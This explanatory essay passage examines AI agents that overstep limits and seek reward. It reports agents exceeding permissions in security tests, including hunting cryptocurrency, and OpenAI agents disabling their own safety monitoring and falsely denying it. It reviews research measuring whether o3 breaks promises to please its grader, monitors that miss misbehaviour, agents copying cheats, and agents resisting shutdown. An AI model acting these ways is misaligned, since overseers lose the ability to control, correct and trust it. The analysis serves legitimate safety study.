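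In a simulated version of the security test, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had correctly concluded that the environment was fake. These percentages are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another model was trying to provoke bad behavior. Such incidents can also happen without a misconfigured environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

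### OpenAI's "over-persistence"

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two cases involving its own agents. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

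That doubt seems justified. An agent that takes a routine instruction as permission has misread its authority, while "over-persistence" implies that the agents were too determined to finish their work. The false denial doesn't fit either account well. An agent that believed it had permission would have had no reason to deny using it, though models also make false statements about their own work by mistake. If OpenAI reran both cases with a clear statement that monitoring must stay on, agents that had misunderstood their instructions should comply.

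In an earlier case, OpenAI had built an internal model to work by itself for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. According to *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company's post, OpenAI had trained the model to keep going without giving up, and the model also persisted when it ran into the limits of its isolated test environment. OpenAI paused internal use and worked to make the model less likely to overstep its permissions while serving a user's aim. The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, similar to how the scope reminder's effect on Claude Mythos 5 faded. The model may have been pursuing its assigned objective but lost track of the limits on how to pursue it.

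### Measuring whether a model works for its grader

An aim learned in training is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards doing the task, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the task itself. Reading the model's reasoning helps only sometimes. OpenAI observed that by the end of one training run, the model's reasoning about tests had become so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

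Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the model's beliefs instead. They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The procedure had three steps:

1. They made two copies of the same version and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that its grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse.
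2. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model has made a promise to a supervisor and can complete the task only by breaking it.
3. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

The documents described what each party rewards but never how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The documents also had to include two parties with opposing preferences, because in trials with only one party, models tended to infer that everyone else shared that party's preference.

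The early version of o3 broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87 and 9 percent. Because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move, Højmark and colleagues compare most of their results on a scale of log-odds:

*Δ* = logit(*R*₁) − logit(*R*₂), where logit(*R*) = ln(*R* / (1 − *R*))

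*R*₁ is the rate of a behavior when the grader favors it and the other party doesn't, and *R*₂ is the rate when their preferences are swapped. For the broken promises, *Δ* is about 0.75 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one, which means that changing the belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 later.

The same trend appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training continued. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little, so greater suggestibility alone doesn't explain the trend. In a separate experiment, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat its tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

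These results are the most direct evidence for a trained aim, because neither persistence nor a misunderstanding about permission would make a model's honesty depend on its grader's preferences. They apply to coding tasks and to versions of o3 without safety training, and they don't show how often the grader's preferences conflict with the user's in real work. The definition covers both a model that values approval for itself and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, so we can't tell from these results which kind of model o3 was becoming.

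The effect may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it isn't decisive, because it was one replication attempt during a training course and the two models were trained differently.

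### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Training can strengthen a trait that nobody chose to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) models this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward. If a share *p* of attempts show the trait and those attempts earn *d* more reward on average, then:

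covariance = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*

Suppose attempts that mention the grader earn 0.1 more reward. If half of all attempts mention it, the covariance between mentioning the grader and reward is 0.025, and the habit grows quickly. If one in a hundred does, the covariance is about 0.001, and the habit grows slowly at first. If none does, the covariance is zero. In the paper's small simulation, a trait correlated with quality increased even though the reward depended only on quality, and a trait that no action displayed couldn't change.

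Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring such pressures. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If 10,000 training attempts are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 1,000 chances to earn reward, compared with 10 chances if there are 1,000 environments. Working out what the grader checks could help in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

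An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. Reward-seeking that starts out very rare can become dominant if training is varied enough, and the rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes.

Doing what the user wants also works as a strategy in every environment if the graders reward it, so the prediction depends heavily on how often they reward something else. The prediction is about how strategies compete during training and doesn't establish that any agent on sale today seeks reward.

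Even if an agent did pursue something other than its assigned task, its aim might not be open-ended. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions and that modest concessions would satisfy many such systems. An agent can reach the highest value of a pass-or-fail score, but not of a score based on money earned, as in Vending-Bench. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* contrasts reward-seekers with schemers, which seek a good score only as a means to a long-term goal. Scheming requires extra reasoning, which training may not reinforce.

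### Do subagents contain the problem or pass it on?

All of the Claude incidents involved a single model working alone, so they don't directly show whether splitting up the work would help, but several of the results suggest it would. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 without the history of the run judged the evidence far better than the model that had been attacking systems for hours, and a new subagent also starts without that history. If a subagent is limited to 20 tool calls, a rule written in its brief stays recent. And if its task is impossible, it can report this to the orchestrator.

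But an orchestrator that has reasoned its way to a false conclusion can lead its subagents to act on it. Suppose it has decided that a real company is part of an exercise. It might tell one subagent to list the company's users and another to look for a particular name, without mentioning any reason for doubt. Neither subagent would have the evidence to see what was wrong. A reviewer that reads the orchestrator's reasoning may also miss the mistake. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of Claude Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it couldn't. Sumner's setup was better because the reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning.

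Agents that can see each other's work might also copy each other's cheating. Anthropic ran a simulation that gives a little evidence on this. The models could find a message board where other agents had left notes on how to attack an outside service, and none of the released models in the test carried out the attack. But cheating on a task is a much smaller step than attacking another company, so agents might copy a teammate's shortcut more readily.

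An agent that copied a shortcut after seeing a teammate use it without penalty may have inferred that the rules allowed it, and so misread what it was authorized to do, or that the shortcut would earn a good score. Telling agents explicitly that the shortcut is forbidden, without changing how they are scored, would help distinguish these explanations.

How far a shortcut could spread probably depends on how the agents communicate. An ordinary subagent's shortcut reaches the others only if the orchestrator repeats it in a brief, but it has more ways to spread through an agent team's messages or a Ralph loop's shared files. If the shortcut comes from an aim the model learned in training, separating the agents won't remove that aim, because they are often runs of the same model. But each would be seeking reward for its own actions, so they might have no reason to work together.

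Limits in the harness can work even when nobody knows which explanation is right, but some work better than others. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would have blocked 66 percent of Claude Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary security exercise. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

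## Will open-ended objectives stay with people?

The agent products of 2026 can run on an open-ended objective as easily as on a bounded task. People and firms seem to keep most of the open-ended objectives for themselves, but the software doesn't require this, so it will last only as long as they prefer it. The main arguments about whether they will continue to prefer it were made before these products existed.

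### Broad capability from bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that very capable AI can take the form of many services, such as translation or engineering design, each of which performs a task and then stops. One of these services is developing new services. Together they could eventually do anything a single general-purpose agent could, although none would have a goal beyond its current task.

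Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as a premise. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This applies to small goals as much as to the terrible ones the thesis is usually cited to warn about. A translation system has finished when it has translated the sentence, however much it knows about history or chemistry. The convergent reasons to survive and gather resources apply only to "goals of indefinite scope and duration". For a task that ends, long-term resource gathering is wasted effort, and developers who optimize for cost would remove it. If a price-list subagent used a tenth of its tokens to look for ways to obtain more tokens, a version that didn't do this would produce the same table for 10 percent less.

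Drexler extends this to tasks as broad as curing cancer. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had imagined a superintelligent system that, given this task, steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of very different jobs, including running experiments, modeling cells, allocating money and treating patients, and that developers would be unlikely to train one system to do all of it as a single task. Oversight is already part of the work, because law and institutional rules require people to oversee several of these jobs.

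Even if machines become better planners than people, Drexler sees little reason for people to give up strategic decisions. A missile-defense system has to act faster than a person can, but a company can take months to choose a strategy, and a system good enough to make that choice can also offer people a short list of options. A strategy that people chose slowly can still include fast responses, as US nuclear strategy does.

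In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares this arrangement to how institutions run large projects. Competing models draft plans and criticize each other's, people choose among the plans, and specialized systems carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets. He accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and preserve itself, but denies that high capability requires such a goal. He sees the spread of orchestration as consistent with his framework.

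Orchestration supports part of the case for open-ended objectives staying with people, since dividing work among specialized, short-lived subagents is now ordinary practice. But this division doesn't show who holds the objective, because an orchestrator told to keep raising a shop's profit would divide the work in the same way. The argument about waste has the same limit, because looking for more resources distracts from compiling a price list but may be a sensible part of making money.

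Drexler recognized this danger in 2019. His "unpleasantly realistic" example was a learning system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system could bet on a fall in prices and then cause one by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Andon Labs has since given agents a much milder version of this objective in real shops. Drexler's argument shows that people could get most of what they need from bounded services, but not that they will be content with them.

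### Slow adoption and gradual trust

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also expect people to remain in control, mainly because of how technologies spread. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society. Narayanan's slides of the same title separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is an innovation, and diffusion includes people learning to create simple apps with that editor. Each stage takes time, and a model's test scores don't show whether the products built on it are useful.

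Narayanan and Kapoor think controlling AI, including specifying what it should do, will become a larger part of many jobs. They also expect firms to withhold important decisions from a system until it has proved reliable on minor ones. The garden shop's owner might let an agent write emails for a season, then let it offer discounts of up to 10 percent, and only later give it a budget. A system that interpreted its instructions too literally would probably fail one of these early trials.

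Kapoor was still presenting this view in early 2026, when Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) advertised a public discussion of the paper. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies or that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 458* that AI can't be treated as normal if it advances as much as he expects.

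Even if a firm needs years to adopt agents, it can then change their objectives in a minute. Once the garden shop uses an agent for its campaigns, moving from "prepare the spring campaign" to "keep raising profit" takes one sentence and no new software. Day-long requests rose rapidly among individual Codex users, which shows how fast people who already have a product can change how they use it, although those requests were larger, not necessarily open-ended.

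Gradual trials are a better safeguard, though they don't test everything. An agent that can only offer small discounts has almost no chance to gather resources. A good record in that role shows that the agent is competent and follows simple limits, but it is very little evidence of how the agent would pursue profit with $100,000 and a bank account.

### Liability, cost and checkable results

Firms also have practical reasons to prefer bounded tasks. If the price-list subagent guesses a password to enter a competitor's website, it has clearly gone beyond its task, but if an agent told to raise profit does the same, it is harder to say that it exceeded its instructions, and more of the blame may fall on whoever wrote them. The owner can also estimate the cost of a bounded task and compare it with quotes from elsewhere. An open-ended objective has no total cost, so the owner has to keep judging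 whether the next month of work is worth paying for. Cheaper models would make that judgment less pressing.

The need to check results is less one-sided than it looks, because some open-ended objectives are easy to measure. Karpathy's research agent received a reliable score after every five-minute experiment, so it could work all night without anyone judging its ideas. Profit is also a number, but a noisy one. Say the garden shop's monthly profit varies with a standard deviation of $1,000, mostly because of the weather, and an agent raises the average by $200. The uncertainty in an average over *n* months is:

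standard error = $1,000 / √*n*

To be fairly confident that the gain is real, the owner would want a standard error of at most $100, half the size of the gain. That takes 100 months of data, or more than eight years. Until then, the owner can evaluate the agent only by reading its plans and judging whether they make sense, so a person stays involved in planning. We should therefore expect people to hand over open-ended objectives first where a fast and trustworthy score exists, as in making software faster or models more accurate, and much later in businesses like garden shops.

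### The advantage of systems that act

An older proposal for safe AI was to build only tools, which recommend an action and leave a person to decide whether to take it. A route planner is a tool, whereas a self-driving car is an agent. Gwern argues in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because tools are slower and less intelligent.

The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If people need *h* hours for their part of a job, agents need *a* hours for theirs, and the agents become *s* times faster, then:

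overall speedup = (*h* + *a*) / (*h* + *a*/*s*)

For a campaign that takes an agent 10 hours and the garden shop's owner 1 hour, the results are:

| Agent's speed | Agent's time | Owner's time | Total | Owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 hours | 1 hour | 11 hours | 9% |
| 10 times faster | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 50% |
| 100 times faster | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 6 minutes | 91% |

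The campaign can finish at most 11 times faster, however fast the agent becomes, unless the owner spends less time on it. Gwern gives the example of automated trading. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, speeding up the rest of the system can make it at most twice as fast as it is now, which would be a severe handicap in that market.

Most of the owner's hour probably goes into reading and approving emails, while deciding what the campaign is for might take ten minutes. Under Amdahl's law, people therefore have reason to give up approvals long before they give up objectives. But faster agents also finish bounded tasks sooner. An agent that once needed a new assignment every ten hours would need one every six minutes at 100 times the speed. The owner could assign much larger tasks that still end, as Sumner did with the translation of Bun. Giving the agent a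 standing objective and letting it find its own tasks would take less effort, and this seems the most plausible way for the pressure to give up approvals to lead people to give up objectives too.

Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs, shows how a human role can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing and people picked among the moves they suggested. From about 2007, human errors, even misclicks, decided more and more games, and people's remaining job was mainly to prepare openings. This counts against Drexler's plan to have people choose from a list of excellent options, because choosing from a list is what stopped being useful. But everyone in advanced chess had the same goal, winning as the rules defined it, whereas people in a business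 disagree about what to aim for, and a better planner doesn't settle that disagreement.

The argument about intelligence is that systems learn more when they can choose what to look at, how long to think and which experiments to run. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached the level of a professional by imitating human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. An agent can always choose to do nothing except report its findings, in which case it works as a tool.

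Gwern's argument is convincing, but it concerns freedom in how an agent carries out a task, and it does not depend on the agent having an open-ended objective. A subagent that picks its next web search, rereads a confusing page and decides when it has enough information uses the advantages Gwern describes, even if its task is strictly bounded.

Gwern's argument relies on what people want. They would rather have "a money pump spitting cash at us" than good advice about shares, and a money pump's task is never complete. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the dangers of superintelligence, similarly argues that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. It adds that training systems to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters,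 and the risk that many systems fail at once could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a person can lose the planning. Someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence available. The tool itself is one of the most useful resources, so the best plan may well be to let it act. The garden shop's owner might ask for three summer options and find that the one with the highest projected profit is "let the agent adjust prices every day". The owner can refuse, but gives up some expected profit each time.

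Drexler proposes that systems present the costs, benefits and risks of several options without optimizing them for acceptance. He acknowledges that competition may still favor systems with perversely appealing messages. He also suggests that a decision maker short of time could scan the options and choose intuitively. That person would keep the authority to decide but exercise little judgment, since whoever wrote the list would have made most of the planning decisions.

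### Uncertainty and endless checking

Bostrom objects to bounded goals themselves. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he applied his earlier point about the 32 paperclips to a far more powerful machine. According to a summary by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, he argues that such a machine might keep making paperclips after reaching its target of a million, or build an enormous computer to look for obscure ways it could have failed. Instructing it to accept a 95 percent chance of success wouldn't be safe either, because it might reach 95 percent by a method people wouldn't expect.

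Budgets and outside evaluators mostly address the worry that an agent will never stop, because they end the run even if the working model is still uncertain. A deadline in the objective goes further, because it also leaves the agent no use for resources after the deadline passes. If the task is to fill the 60 cells of the price list by noon, nothing the agent does in the afternoon can change whether it succeeded. *Superintelligence 12*, notes from a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, lists short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfill among the possible remedies. The discussion below the notes includes a proposal to limit an agent's computing cycles, energy and working area, though participants also noted that Bostrom thought such limits would be extremely hard to make work.

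These remedies assume that the agent can't change its own limits. If it could, would it have a reason to? Let *P*₁ be its chance of success within the budget, *P*₂ its chance with extra resources, and *q* the probability that reaching for those resources leads the operator to stop the run and discard the result. An agent that cares only about success gains by reaching for them if (1 − *q*)*P*₂ is greater than *P*₁, which means:

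*q* < 1 − *P*₁/*P*₂

| Chance of success now | Chance with extra resources | Reaching for them pays only if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 90% | 44% |

An agent that has almost certainly finished its task should not spend more of its budget on checking if there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody would notice and cancel the work. In Bostrom's scenario, the machine is so powerful that nobody could stop it, so that chance is practically zero and endless checking is worthwhile. Endless checking is generally not worthwhile for agents that an operator can observe and shut down.

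The second row is more worrying for present systems. An agent stuck halfway through a bounded task can have a strong reason to exceed its limits, even at considerable risk of being stopped. Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency when it needed an account, not after it had finished and begun to doubt its success. A token budget doesn't prevent this, because guessing a password takes very few tokens. Permissions enforced by the harness can prevent it, and giving the agent an honest way to give up makes it less likely to try.

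If a model has learned to aim for a favorable verdict from an evaluator, misleading the evaluator becomes a useful way to get one. The evaluator's independence then helps only to the extent that the model can't influence what the evaluator reads.

### Choosing subgoals and holding the final goal

Another objection is that people do set the overall goal, but this is a formality because the orchestrator effectively sets the objectives. For example, an orchestrator that turns "keep raising profit" into a newsletter, a loyalty program and a new supplier has decided what the shop will do.

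A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while a subgoal is worth pursuing only because it serves something else. Both can produce the same work for months. The difference appears when circumstances change, as it would if the orchestrator held profit as a means of serving the owner instead of as a final goal:

| Event | Profit is a means of serving the owner | Profit is the final goal |
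|---|---|---|
| New subscribers turn out not to buy plants | The orchestrator drops the newsletter | The orchestrator drops the newsletter |
| A larger advertising account becomes available | Useful, if the owner would approve | Useful |
| The owner decides to run the shop as a charity | The reason to pursue profit is gone | The orchestrator has a reason to prevent the change |
| The owner closes the shop in May | Nothing is lost that the owner still wants | The orchestrator loses its June sales |

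The distinction matters most for the last two events, because resistance to correction and shutdown depends on the agent holding the goal as final. A larger account helps the orchestrator in both cases, so the objection is half right. A broad subgoal is enough to make resources attractive, even to an agent that would stop as soon as its owner asked. It is also hard to tell the two cases apart from ordinary work. In the first row, for example, dropping a failed newsletter shows only that the newsletter was a subgoal.

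There may be a natural pressure toward the safer case. The AI safety researcher Max Harms agrees that a process pursuing a subgoal will tend to resemble a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction. He points out that pursuing money is fine until it damages the ends the money was meant to serve, so the larger process needs to be able to abort or modify its parts. But he adds that chefs in a restaurant have reason to be predictable and visible to each other because they are working toward the same overall ends, and this reason doesn't extend to outsiders. An orchestrator could be considerate toward its owner and the other agents in the shop while treating a competitor the way Claude Fable 5 did in Andon Labs' simulation.

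Software can also make a subgoal more rigid than anyone intended. Suppose the owner plans to move to smaller premises and sets the goal "sell as much stock as possible". The move falls through, but the owner forgets about the agent. In Codex, the harness would keep inserting the stored objective into each new turn, and unless the owner had included the reason, nothing in the record would show that the goal had lost its purpose. The agent would behave for a while as if selling stock were a final goal, without the model valuing it at all. Including the purpose and an expiry date in the goal would help, and takes one extra sentence.

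The more plans that would satisfy an instruction, the more the orchestrator decides. "Six emails by March 1 for under $2,000" leaves it almost nothing to choose except wording and timing. "Raise profit" is compatible with almost any business plan, so the owner's control lies mostly in the power to intervene. Drexler's separation of planning, choosing and acting would return some control to the owner, who would pick the subgoals from competing proposals, but it would also bring back the delay that Gwern expects competition to remove.

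### Changes that would favor each side

Greater autonomy alone wouldn't decide between these positions. Both Drexler and Gwern would expect agents to run longer and ask for fewer approvals as they improve. More specific changes would help to separate them:

| What to observe | Objectives are staying with people | Objectives are moving to agents |
|---|---|---|
| The largest requests | They grow but keep a completion condition | More of them have no end, such as "keep improving sales" |
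| What happens when a task ends | A person decides on the next one | An orchestrator finds the next one itself |
| Plans that agents propose | People still reject or rewrite many of them | People accept nearly all of them unread |
| Contracts and insurance | They require a named person to set each objective | They cover agents that set their own within a budget |
| Businesses run by agents | They remain experiments | They beat similar businesses run by people for several years |

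The third row could mislead, because people would also accept more plans if the plans got better. A company could check by occasionally inserting a harmless but obvious mistake into a plan, such as scheduling a spring campaign for October, and counting how many users catch it. If acceptance rises and users still catch the mistakes, they are supervising good plans. If they stop catching them, the agent is choosing the objectives under a broad instruction, even though users still approve its plans.

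The last row is the hardest test for Drexler and for Narayanan and Kapoor, since owners who see a rival's agent making more money will forgo profit if they keep planning for themselves. The corresponding test for Gwern is whether firms with very fast agents keep giving them bounded tasks. Handing over the objective should be most profitable in a competitive market with a quick and reliable score, so if firms in such a market still give their agents bounded tasks after years, the pressure to hand it over is weaker than Gwern claims.
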